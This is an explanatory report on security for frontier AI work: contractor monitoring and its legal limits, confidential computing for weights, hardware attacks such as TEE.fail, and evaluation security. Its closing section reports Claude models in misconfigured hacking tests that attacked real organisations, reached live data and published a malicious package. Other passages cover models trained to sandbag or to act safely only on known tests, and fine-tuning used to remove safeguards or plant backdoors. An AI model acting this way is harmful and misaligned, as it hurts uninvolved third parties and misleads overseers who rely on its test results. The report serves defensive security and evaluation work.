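Dishonest contractors are presumably rare, so even a good detector mostly flags honest people. Suppose a vendor has 10,000 contractors, five of them dishonest, and uses a detector that catches 80 percent of the dishonest ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag four dishonest people and about 100 honest ones, so only about 4 percent of the people flagged would be dishonest.

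An alarm raises the chance that a particular contractor is dishonest from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 26, which is enough to justify a phone call but far from enough to justify dismissal. If each case takes two hours, one analyst needs more than five weeks to investigate every alarm. If the vendor runs the detector every month and its errors fall at random, about 11 percent of honest contractors will face at least one false alarm in a year. But the errors may well fall mostly on people with unusual habits, such as a parent who works at night.

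| Change to the detector or the group | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| It wrongly flags only 0.1% | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| Two independent detectors must both flag the person | 3.2 | 1 | 76% |
| It covers only 500 people, including three of the five | 2.4 | 5 | 33% |

Requiring two detectors to agree looks best, but it helps less in practice because real detectors are seldom independent. An honest traveller working at night from a new address could trigger both. Narrowing the monitored group also helps, but then nobody is looking for the two dishonest people outside it.

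### Insider-threat programmes

An insider-threat programme combines technical alerts with what managers and personnel staff know about people. NIST's control for such programmes, PM-12, requires a team drawn from several departments. Its guidance cites compelling evidence that some insider crimes follow visible trouble at work, such as lasting resentment or conflicts with colleagues, and suggests using these signs to decide whom to monitor more closely. This can lead to closer surveillance of someone who complained about late pay, and NIST warns that using personnel records raises serious privacy concerns.

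The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for information security, personnel security, physical security, legal and HR staff to work together in the programme. Monitoring increases with a person's sensitivity level. At the two lowest levels it consists of periodic criminal-record checks and account audits, while at the highest the developer closely monitors how people use the most restricted systems. Signs of risk can lead to suspended access. The draft leaves the thresholds, and the differences between countries' laws, to a separate document. It also counts a misbehaving AI model as a kind of insider but doesn't yet include measures specific to that threat.

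Using vendors makes an insider-threat programme harder to run. The developer has the logs, but the vendor knows whether a contractor is angry about her pay or has stopped answering messages. Unless their contract lets them share this information, neither sees all the warning signs. The Frontier Model Forum recommends training staff about insider threats so that colleagues hold one another accountable. Annotators who have never met can do little to hold one another accountable, but a vendor can give them a confidential address for reporting bribe offers.

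### Tracking software at xAI and data vendors

In July 2025 xAI told the tutors who train its Grok chatbot to install Hubstaff, a tracking program. According to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Puts His AI Company's Employees Under Surveillance*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, the deadline was July 11 and the rule covered tutors without a company computer, who would have to use their own. xAI then let tutors who were waiting for a company computer install it later. The tutors were employees, but they did much the same work as many contract annotators.

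Allowing tutors to run Hubstaff on a company laptop made sense for security as well as privacy, because the program is harder to tamper with there and less likely to record a tutor's family photographs. But Hubstaff is a productivity tool, and a record that someone typed for six hours is little evidence of whether they copied anything.

Data vendors use similar tools, partly because many of them pay by the hour. A vendor that pays for each finished task has less reason to record screens. Mercor's contractors allege that the 2026 breach exposed screenshots of their work, and the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, an AI-generated summary, also mentions "AI proctoring". On the freelance marketplace Upwork, a program takes a screenshot about every ten minutes during hourly work, but freelancers can delete a screenshot if they give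 up the pay for that period. This protects their privacy but makes the screenshots nearly useless as evidence of theft, because a thief would be willing to lose ten minutes' pay.

### Home cameras at call centres

In March 2021 Teleperformance, a French company that runs call centres for other businesses, told some of its British home workers to expect cameras that would check whether they were eating, looking at their phones or leaving their desks, according to The Irish Times' *European call centre accused of intrusively monitoring home workers*. Exit reported that the software would scan at random and flag breaches, and that workers had to make an entry in a system before getting a glass of water. After the plan became public, the company said it would not use the software in Britain.

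A call-centre union in Albania complained to the data protection commissioner at the end of 2020, and the commissioner ruled that Teleperformance could not use webcams to monitor people at home. One worker there told reporters that the company dismissed her after she objected to video monitoring in her parents' house.

Colombian staff received a contract that allowed AI-powered cameras, voice analysis and the storage of data from family members, according to an NBC News report quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Colombia* (2021). 9to5Mac, covering the same report, describes a woman who worked in her bedroom and signed because she feared losing her job. Her supervisor had told her she would otherwise have to leave the Apple account. Apple said it prohibits its suppliers from monitoring staff by video.

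MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Call Center Worker Complaints About Plans to Monitor Them* (2021) reports that Teleperformance said the contract obtained consent for a range of possible situations, and that workers said managers attributed the extra monitoring to clients. TBIJ's *Class action suit launched over Teleperformance working conditions* (2023) reports that the company signed a labour-rights agreement with the union federation UNI Global in December 2022, and another for its 40,000 Colombian staff. Of these outcomes, only the Albanian ruling was a regulator's decision on the cameras. An AI developer whose contract demands room monitoring could easily end up in Apple's position, publicly associated with monitoring in workers' bedrooms.

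### Legal limits in France and Britain

European regulators accept logs much more readily than screenshots or cameras. On December 19, 2024, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 for excessive surveillance, including of staff who worked from home. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025) describes software that took screenshots every 3 to 15 minutes and counted periods of similar length without typing or mouse movement as inactivity. The company docked the pay of staff who didn't make up the time. The CNIL found no legal basis for the practice. It also objected that the company had told staff about the software only orally and had not done a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people affected.

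Privacy Laws & Business' *France* identifies the software as Time Doctor, an ordinary commercial product, so a vendor can't assume that a popular program is lawful. But the company was measuring working time, and security may justify more monitoring. CNIL's *Les outils informatiques au travail* (2018), a fact sheet on computers at work, allows very intrusive monitoring only in exceptional circumstances with a strong security need. Guarding model weights might qualify, but reviewing questions about leases almost certainly would not. Constant webcam use, permanent screen sharing and keystroke recording are not allowed for ordinary remote work, according to Service-Public.fr's *Company monitoring of telework employee* (2022).

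Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2023) allows monitoring that is necessary, proportionate and respectful of workers' rights. Its guidance counts contractors and platform workers as workers. The ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers* says that people expect more privacy at home, that recording device activity is likely to capture too much personal information, and that webcam pictures are particularly hard to justify. The ICO is reviewing this guidance because of a change in the law.

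Under the same guidance, a company cannot justify monitoring its workers solely because a customer makes it a condition of business. If a developer demands screenshots, a British vendor must decide for itself whether they are necessary, and should refuse if it isn't confident that they are lawful. The ICO recommends using the least invasive means to prevent data loss, such as blocking a suspicious transfer and letting the worker ask for a review, rather than examining all of the worker's traffic.

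A signed consent form rarely solves the problem in Europe, because regulators doubt that people can freely refuse something their income depends on. The woman in Colombia is a good example of how hard it can be to refuse.

### Platform workers and US state law

A European Union directive on platform work, which member states must put into national law by December 2, 2026, is likely to cover many annotation platforms. It prohibits platforms from using automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations. It also requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The automatic pause in the reviewer's case might therefore be unlawful for a contractor in Spain. A limit of 60 unreviewed tasks an hour for every account would have nearly the same effect without a decision about her.

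American law is looser and differs between states. New York, Connecticut and Delaware mainly require employers to give notice, according to Fisher Phillips' *Maine sets new restrictions on workplace monitoring and surveillance*. New York also requires new employees to acknowledge the notice. Connecticut's definition of monitoring covers information collected on an employer's premises, so it may not apply to work done at home.

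Maine went further in 2026. According to the Maine Department of Labor's *Maine Employer Surveillance* (2026), employers may not use audiovisual monitoring in an employee's home unless the job requires it, or install data-collecting apps on employees' own devices without their authorisation. The law firm Fisher Phillips describes the home ban as covering surveillance in general, but summaries by the department and the Maine Legislature limit it to audiovisual monitoring, so server logs should be unaffected. The firm thinks the definition of an employee may include some contractors. Fines are at most $500 per violation.

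Nobody has settled when a job "requires" a camera. Edward Halle, a privacy manager interviewed in *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (Bussewitz, 2026), thinks that a nurse who sees patients by video needs one, but that ordinary desk work almost certainly doesn't require a webcam to monitor productivity. A camera used to protect test questions falls somewhere between these two cases.

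Close supervision creates another legal risk in the United States. Courts consider how much control a company has over a worker when they decide whether she is an independent contractor. A vendor that records her screen and deducts pay for pauses gives her better grounds to claim an employee's rights, such as overtime pay. Annotators have brought claims of this kind against Scale AI and Surge AI.

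### Whether monitoring makes people more honest

The best evidence that monitoring reduces theft comes from restaurants. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by waiters from patterns in sales records. Theft that the software could identify fell by about a fifth, and sales rose. Most of the change came from staff behaving differently, rather than from dishonest staff leaving.

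People respond differently to reduced monitoring. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) describes an experiment at a company whose call-centre staff could earn more by reporting donations that nobody had promised. The researchers varied how often the company seemed to catch false reports. A significant share of the staff cheated more when checks seemed rarer, but many others didn't respond to the change. Whether staff responded was related to how well they thought the company treated them.

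Surveillance may make some people less honest. In an experiment reported in *Stripped of Agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2021), people who knew they were being monitored cheated more, apparently because they felt less responsible for their own behaviour. The effect was weaker when they considered the monitoring fair. A meta-analysis of 70 samples by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) found that electronic monitoring was correlated with slightly more misconduct and stress and slightly lower job satisfaction, but not with performance. These correlations don't show that monitoring causes misconduct, since companies may monitor more where misconduct is already common.

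These findings are compatible because the restaurant software examined transactions for a specific kind of theft, much as server logs do, whereas watching everything a person does may cause resentment without making detection much more likely. A developer that tells contractors exactly which actions it logs, and why, probably gets most of the deterrence while causing little resentment.

There is less evidence on turnover, and none of these studies followed remote annotators. Dissatisfied people tend to leave more often, so intrusive monitoring may raise turnover somewhat. That would also weaken security, because every replacement is another person who reads the grading instructions. For a vendor with 4,000 departures a year, a 10% rise would mean 400 more people reading them each year.

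### Recordings as something to steal

A screenshot of a contractor's work contains the text the developer wants to protect, and may also show her bank balance. If 10,000 contractors each work four hours a day and a program takes six screenshots an hour of each contractor's screen, the vendor collects 240,000 screenshots a day and 60 million in a working year. Someone who steals that archive may get material from most of the vendor's projects without needing access to the tasks themselves.

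The companies that make monitoring software can leak data too. Northeastern University's *Companies share workers’ information with third-party firms like Google and Facebook* (2026) announced a study of nine common monitoring products. As Bussewitz describes it, the researchers signed up as an employer, logged in as a worker and captured the data each product sent. All nine, including Hubstaff, shared names, email addresses or other identifying details with outside companies. They also sent data about workers' online activity to 145 outside domains, including one owned by the Russian search company Yandex. The findings don't concern screenshots, but a list of people who work for an AI company's vendor would help anyone looking for a contractor to bribe.

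A developer can reduce this risk considerably by recording less. If a contractor uses a remote desktop, the developer can record the session in its own data centre instead of installing anything on the contractor's computer. The recording then shows the task but not any email the contractor has open outside the remote desktop. The developer can also record only when someone opens an especially valuable document, such as the master grading manual, since a log entry is enough for everything else.

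Deleting screenshots after five working days would leave 1.2 million instead of 60 million. But thefts can go unnoticed for longer, as in the Coinbase case, where the alleged photographing went on for months. It therefore seems sensible to keep recordings for about a week and logs, which contain much less personal information, for several months. The CNIL's 2018 fact sheet sets a maximum of six months for connection logs, while its 2021 recommendation on security logs normally allows up to a year.

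If the developer keeps the recordings on its own systems, the vendor and the monitoring company no longer handle them, but this only helps if the developer guards the recordings as carefully as it guards the tasks. The French property company let several people share one administrator account for its tracking software, so nobody could tell who had looked at the data. Each person who may view recordings needs a separate login, and the system should log each viewing.

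### What can be done after a leak

An automatic pause can stop a theft halfway, but most monitoring produces evidence only after somebody has read or copied the data. That evidence can still help the developer work out what to replace. Suppose a thief opened 60 of a project's 2,000 test questions, and each costs $200 to replace. A reliable log lets the developer replace only those 60, for $12,000. Otherwise, it has to spend $400,000 on a new set or keep using questions that may have leaked.

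If the contractor herself is the thief, the developer should count every question her account has ever opened as exposed, including those she opened for her normal work, because the log cannot show which ones she photographed.

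## Running weights on machines outside the developer's control

A developer can log and control access only on its own systems. Sometimes the weights have to leave those systems, for example because an evaluator needs the model on its own servers or a partner wants it in its own data centre. Whoever administers those outside machines can normally copy anything on them, and the developer may never find out.

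### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers in universities, government and industry. Meta reviewed applications case by case, and the licence ruled out commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The largest model had 65 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, for a total of 130 gigabytes. A 100-megabit home connection can download that in about three hours.

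Meta told The Verge that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but defended its release strategy. Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, later wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how the company had assessed the risks. That July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

Meta checked researchers before they downloaded the weights, but each then had a complete, readable copy protected only by the licence. Confidential computing lets a developer send a copy that works only on approved machines and that the machines' owner cannot read.

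### How a machine can hide data from its owner

Encryption protects a file on a disk or in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt the file to calculate with it. Anyone with full control of the computer can then read the decrypted data from memory. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted data exist, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), they aren't yet practical for AI models.

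Confidential computing instead decrypts data only inside a trusted execution environment ("protected environment" below), a part of the hardware that the machine's owner can't look into. A protected environment has four main features.

- **A built-in key.** The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
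- **Encrypted memory.** Whenever a protected environment starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the environment keeps in memory. The machine's administrators see only scrambled data.
- **Measured start-up.** As the software loads, each layer calculates a fingerprint of the next layer before starting it. A change to a single character gives a different fingerprint.
- **Attestation.** The chip signs the fingerprints together with a new random number from the developer, much as a hardware key does at login.

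The developer withholds the decryption key for the weights until it has checked this report, then sends the key in a form that only the protected environment can read.

Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether it is safe. A program written to upload the weights to a thief would still produce a valid report. Somebody therefore has to read the source code and confirm that the running program was built from it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) recommends reproducible builds, which let anyone turn the source code into an identical program and compare its fingerprint with that of the running one.

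AI models also need protection on the graphics processor (GPU), where most of the calculation takes place. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes NVIDIA's H100 as the first GPU to support confidential computing. The server's main processor also handles the weights and prompts in readable form, so it needs its own protected environment. According to Intel's documentation, trust in the GPU depends on the main processor's environment. A flaw in the main processor can therefore expose data on both chips.

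### One model transfer, step by step

The table uses the example of a developer sending a model to a partner's data centre. It follows the sequence in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* and adds what the developer must trust at each step.

| Step | What the developer must trust |
|---|---|
| 1. The developer builds the software that will run the model, encrypts the weights and writes a rule for releasing the key | Its own build machines, and any outside code in the software |
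| 2. The partner receives and stores the encrypted weights | The encryption, for as long as the weights are worth stealing |
| 3. The partner starts the software on its server | The partner to keep the server running, but not to keep the weights secret |
| 4. A verifier sends a random number, and both chips return signed fingerprints | The manufacturers' certificates, and that nobody has extracted a chip's signing key |
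| 5. The verifier compares the fingerprints with a list of approved ones | The verifier, and whoever keeps the list current |
| 6. A key service sends the key into the protected environment | Everyone who can change the release rule |
| 7. The software decrypts the weights and starts answering prompts | The software, and the physical security of the server |

The sixth step is the one a remote contractor could most easily abuse. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that someone with the developer's cloud administrator account could, with a simple edit to the rule, give themselves the right to decrypt the weights without attacking the protected environment. A contract engineer who maintains the key service may be able to make that edit, so changing the rule should require two people, as copying the weights does. The paper also suggests keeping the key service offline except when a model needs to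 start.

The fifth step fails if nobody removes old software from the approved list. An attacker could start an old version with a known flaw, pass attestation because its fingerprint is still on the list, and use the flaw to read the weights.

The check usually happens only once, when the software starts, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. If a developer finds a flaw on Tuesday, a server that started on Monday still has the key. The developer could write the software to shut itself down every week, so the server has to pass the current check to get the key again.

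If Meta had distributed LLaMA this way, a researcher who posted the 130-gigabyte file would have released only unreadable data. But applicants would have needed suitable servers, which few of them had in early 2023, and could have run only software that Meta approved. Many researchers wanted the weights so that they could modify the model and write their own programs to study it.

### Products, and what they cost to run

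Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, describes a design and its risks but doesn't report that Anthropic runs its models this way. The paper covers only running finished models, not training or interpretability research.

Other companies say they have gone further. The AI developer Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a service the company sells that runs models in an environment the cloud operator cannot read. In June 2026 NVIDIA announced that Apple would use NVIDIA chips with confidential computing to run some of its models on Google's cloud.

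NVIDIA also publishes a blueprint for developers that want to run secret models in customers' own data centres. In this design the developer never sees the customer's prompts or the model's answers. A hospital may well want that privacy, but the developer loses the logs it would use to notice misuse, such as a customer collecting answers to train an imitation of the model. If the customer agrees, the developer could build a misuse filter into the approved software that reports only the number of blocked requests.

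Confidential computing causes a modest loss of speed. When NVIDIA tested it with an open 397-billion-parameter model on one of its newer systems, output fell by between 1 and 7.5 percent. The company advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance, but the average loss across its 14 test settings was just under 4 percent. At that average, a developer that needed 1,000 chips would need about 40 more. NVIDIA also lists the delay before the first word of an answer as one of its measurements, but its results table doesn't include it.

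Large models are harder to protect because they run on many chips, and data travelling between the chips needs encryption too. NVIDIA's B200 and B300 systems can encrypt this data across up to eight GPUs. Its Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends encryption to 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat.

### Keeping the questions and the model secret from each other

An evaluator may want to keep its test questions secret, but if it sends them through the developer's ordinary interface, the developer can read them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer could then train its model to underperform on those tests, or to behave safely only on them. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model itself, but then the developer would have to hand over the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator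 received unencrypted frontier weights so that it could keep its questions secret.

A protected environment can hold both the questions and the weights. Each side checks the attestation, sends in its own material and approves the code, and only the agreed results leave the environment. The side that rents the server can switch it off but should not be able to see more than the other side.

Anthropic, the UK's AI Safety Institute and the non-profit OpenMined tried this in 2024, using public stand-ins for the secret material. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model that had long been public, and the institute supplied biology questions. Once both were in place, the evaluation took under two hours. Computation is very unlikely to have taken most of that time, since the sample contained only five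 rows. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that the evaluators could still see the model's architecture, though not its weights.

The 2026 trial by Trask and colleagues used real confidential material. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the evaluation institute AVERI tested it on unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry body that runs AI benchmarks. The questions covered subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own set of questions.

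Neither side wants to reveal all of its code, but hidden code might send data out. The method therefore lets each side black out parts of its code, while the environment confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list would include multiplying two tables of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection.

Google's model didn't fully meet this condition. Some of its code relied on Google's own functions, which AVERI couldn't inspect and the software couldn't check against the list. The researchers judged that replacing these functions would take too much work, and AVERI accepted the exception. The trial also ran on Google's cloud, and Google's service signed and verified the attestation. AVERI therefore had to trust Google considerably more than the method is supposed to require. The weights never had to leave Google's infrastructure, so the trial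 provides little evidence of how safe they would be in a third party's data centre.

The trial used one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a terabyte of weights would need at least 13. Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 5 percent, a figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article rather than their own measurements. They say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. An evaluator with three weeks before a release may find that work a bigger obstacle than a loss of speed.

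### Attacks on the hardware

The suppliers of this technology do not claim that it stops someone who can physically tamper with the server. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks, side channels (leaks through things like timing or power use), flaws in the software that runs the model, and a dishonest administrator of the key service.

Academic researchers have shown how much these exclusions matter.

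| Attack | Hardware affected | Equipment cost | Manufacturers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel and AMD servers with an older type of memory | About $50 | Physical attacks are out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel servers with the older memory | Under $1,000 | The same |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel and AMD servers with current memory, and NVIDIA GPUs that depend on them | Under $1,000 | Intel: still out of scope. AMD: no fix planned |
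| StackWarp (2026) | AMD servers | None, but the attacker must control the host's software | AMD released updates |

TEE.fail is the most serious of these attacks for AI developers. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted attestation signing keys from fully updated machines. They could then run AI software outside any protected environment while still passing NVIDIA's attestation. In the transfer above, the fourth step would appear to succeed, and the developer would send its decryption key to a machine whose owner could read everything. The Hacker News (2025) reports that this was the first such attack on DDR5, the current type of server memory.

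Intel (2025) replied that the work did not change its earlier position on physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason. The manufacturers have been consistent, since they never promised protection against this kind of attack. But NVIDIA elsewhere describes theft by the infrastructure's owner as the biggest risk for companies that supply models, and the owner can open the server undisturbed.

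An administrator could exploit StackWarp, a flaw published by researchers at the German institute CISPA, without touching the machine. The manufacturer can fix such flaws with updates, and a developer can refuse to release its key to a server that hasn't installed them. The technology's protection against administrators therefore depends on how quickly everyone installs updates.

### The gaps in the SL5 draft

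The draft SL5 standard asks for AI chips that protect a model even if an attacker controls the rest of the server, intercepts data between chips or physically attacks the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues find that current products fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on the main processor's protected environment, a dependence that TEE.fail exploited. Current chips also cannot stop composition attacks, which combine permitted operations to extract data.

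With Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, a developer doesn't have to trust the machine's main processor. The draft calls the design promising but says that new security features take years to reach finished chips, so developers need to negotiate with manufacturers while a chip is still being designed.

For its two highest security levels, RAND requires the protected environment to resist physical attacks, generate and store the encryption key itself, and run only audited, signed code, according to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. A careful developer can meet the last two conditions through its own engineering, but resistance to physical attacks depends on the chip. No developer can meet that condition with hardware whose manufacturer excludes physical attacks from its threat model.

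### Where a developer can safely send weights

With confidential computing, a developer needs to trust the host's administrators much less, because they can manage the servers, install updates and see the encrypted files without being able to read the weights. It also makes a stolen disk nearly useless. These are large improvements over handing out a readable copy, as Meta did, and probably justify the small loss of speed whenever weights go to somebody else's machines.

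Even with hardware attestation, someone has to control physical access to the servers, and at a partner's site that is the partner. A developer can inspect the site, require two people to be present whenever anyone opens a server, and accept attestation only from the particular chips it knows are there, so that a signing key extracted from a chip elsewhere would not be enough to get the weights. These measures work poorly if the partner is the likely thief, because the partner employs the guards. In that case the weights should stay in a building the developer controls, and the partner should use the model remotely.

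A contractor's own laptop is the least secure of these machines, because he can physically open it at home unobserved. Most of the protected environments described here also need server hardware that an ordinary laptop lacks. Disk encryption doesn't protect the weights from the contractor, because he knows the password.

Model weights may also be small enough to fit on a laptop. A terabyte of weights compressed to a sixteenth of its size takes up about 63 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of some expensive laptops, and smaller models fit without compression. Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops, a risk that confidential computing cannot yet reduce. A contractor who needs to work with a secret model from home should connect to a protected server in a guarded building and use the home machine only to display the work.

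## Evaluation environments and outside evaluators

Most outside evaluators send prompts to a model on the developer's servers and record what it does, so they never hold the weights. But many tests now require the model to carry out a task, such as breaking into a computer network, and someone has to build a network for it to attack. People may want to steal the contents of this test environment, and the model may find a way out of it.

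### Two boundaries

An evaluation environment needs two boundaries. One keeps outsiders and dishonest staff from taking the test questions or the records of the model's answers, or from gaining unauthorized access to the model. The other keeps the tested model from affecting anything outside the test.

Suppose a developer hires a firm to measure how well an unreleased model can hack. The firm sets up a few computers for an invented company, hides a short secret text (a "flag") on one of them and tells the model to find it. Security professionals train with the same exercise, called capture the flag. The firm's software sends the task to the model through the developer's interface. The model replies with a command, and the software runs it in a sandbox (an isolated computer) and sends back the result. This repeats until the model finds the flag or the run ends.

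The model stays on the developer's servers, but its commands run in the evaluation firm's sandbox. If the sandbox has an open internet connection, a command meant for a fictional company in the test can reach a real one. The model's usual safeguards may also be off.

The firm can't seal the environment completely, since its software has to reach the model. Each added convenience, such as a service for installing software, creates another connection to secure.

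### When an outside firm hosts the test

The developer controls both boundaries when it hosts the evaluation environment. If the outside evaluator hosts the environment instead, the developer keeps the controls on its own interface but loses most of the others.

| Control | What happens when the firm hosts the test |
|---|---|
| Permissions on the test questions | Replaced by the firm's permissions and a contract |
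| Permissions on the model | Preserved for the firm as a whole, but lost for individuals if they share a key |
| Record of the model's commands | Preserved, because every command passes through the developer's interface |
| Network settings of the sandbox | Replaced by the firm's assurances, or by tests the developer asks for |
| Power to stop a run | Mostly preserved, though programs already running in the sandbox continue |

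The developer can read what the model tried to do even if the sandbox is on another continent, but it usually cannot see the network traffic. It may therefore not know whether a command reached a simulated computer or a real one.

For the people boundary, the firm's most valuable item is probably the key to an unreleased model with reduced safeguards. A thief could use it much as the outside group used Mythos Preview. Attackers already target evaluators. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reported that attackers stole one of its keys in 2026 and later probed its public systems. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

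### How leaked questions spoil a score

Suppose a model can solve half of all problems of a certain kind, so it should score about 50 percent on a new test of 200. If 40 of those problems and their answers leak into its training data and it memorises them, it will get those 40 right and about half of the other 160. Its score will rise to about 60 percent, although it is no more capable than before.

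The evaluator could check for a leak by writing 200 new problems and comparing scores on the old and new sets. With tests of this size, a gap of ten points would appear by chance about one time in twenty, so even this expensive check gives only moderate evidence of a leak. A smaller leak would probably go unnoticed.

The damage from leaked answers depends on what the test measures. In a test of hacking ability, they make the model look more dangerous than it is, which may needlessly delay a release. Leaks are worse in a test of safe behaviour, because they make the model look safer than it is.

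Some test writers put the same random string in every file so that developers can find and remove the files from training data. This works only if the developer looks for the string and whoever copied the questions left it in. Splitting up the work protects more reliably against dishonest contractors. If ten remote contractors each write 20 of the 200 problems and see no others, one person's leak can raise the score in this example by only five points.

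### The RUSI taskforce's framework

The most systematic public account of the people boundary appeared in May 2026. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts from developers, evaluators, government and the security industry. Google supported the project, which covers only models whose weights are secret. The framework has seven categories of risk:

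- Model theft, which includes copying the weights and training an imitation on the model's answers.
- Capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation, a lasting change to the model itself, such as a hidden misbehaviour.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass, which gets round the safeguards without changing the model.
- Accidental exposure of sensitive information.
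- Credential compromise, meaning stolen passwords or keys.
- Access persistence, when access continues after the work has ended.

A matrix pairs these risks, plus "weaponisation" (using the model to do real harm), with the types of access an evaluator might have. The summary of the framework lists six types of access, but the matrix has eight rows, partly because it separates training data from evaluation data. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that type of access. A medium rating means the access helps noticeably, and a low rating means it contributes little or only indirectly. A dash means the combination has no rating.

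| Access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
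| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. The row for tools and connections has no rating for stolen credentials. This looks like a mistake, because that type of access includes authentication tokens and another table in the same paper links it to credential compromise.

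The row for changing internals has the most high ratings. Suppose a developer lets an evaluator fine-tune a copy of a model to test how easily someone could remove its safety behaviour. If she is dishonest, or someone takes over her account, the altered copy may help with tasks the original would refuse, which explains the high ratings for jailbreak and weaponisation. She could also plant hidden misbehaviour, which matters a great deal if the copy returns to ordinary use. If her access stays open after the study, she can keep making changes. The rating for theft is only medium, presumably because she can alter the model without being able to download it.

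The paper's table of security controls lists several measures the developer can take in this case, including fine-tuning in a sandbox, time-limited access, and keys that expire automatically. But it has no row for model manipulation, one of the main dangers of this type of access. The developer could fill the gap by deleting every altered copy when the study ends, so that none can reach other users.

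For each risk, the table lists technical, procedural and contractual controls and states who is responsible for them. The developer alone is responsible in 8 of the 21 cases, including all the technical ones, and shares responsibility with the evaluator in the other 13. This division suits an evaluator who works on the developer's systems, but not a firm that hosts its own environment, because only that firm can set up the data-loss filters and separate its staff's accounts. For a developer dealing with such a firm, the most useful control listed is probably the security assessment of the evaluator before it gets access.

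The framework's controls mostly protect the people boundary, another limit that soon became important. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that a model may misbehave without any attacker, but they concentrate on what people do.

### Claude models on the open internet

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during capture-the-flag tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the tests used an environment from the security company Irregular. Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, had previously worked with Anthropic on confidential computing.

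Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew. The prompts also didn't limit where the models could look for the flag.

In the most serious case, the invented target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was available. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

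Anthropic found the incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar one on July 21. Anthropic began a review on July 23, stopped all its hacking tests that day and had identified the three incidents by July 24. The earliest dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

The review covered 141,006 runs, six of which were involved in the incidents. A person spending ten minutes on each transcript would need almost twelve working years to read them all. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had generally used automated reviews on a sample of transcripts. Sampling works well for common problems but often misses rare, serious ones. A random sample of one in a hundred runs would have had about a 6 percent chance of including any of the six, and a sample of one in ten about a 47 percent chance.

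A later assessment by Anthropic describes a fourth case, which the July review missed because its search didn't include the relevant transcripts. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 attacked a real target. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further cases as severe. The same partner had built the environments in all four cases, and they had the same kind of misconfiguration.

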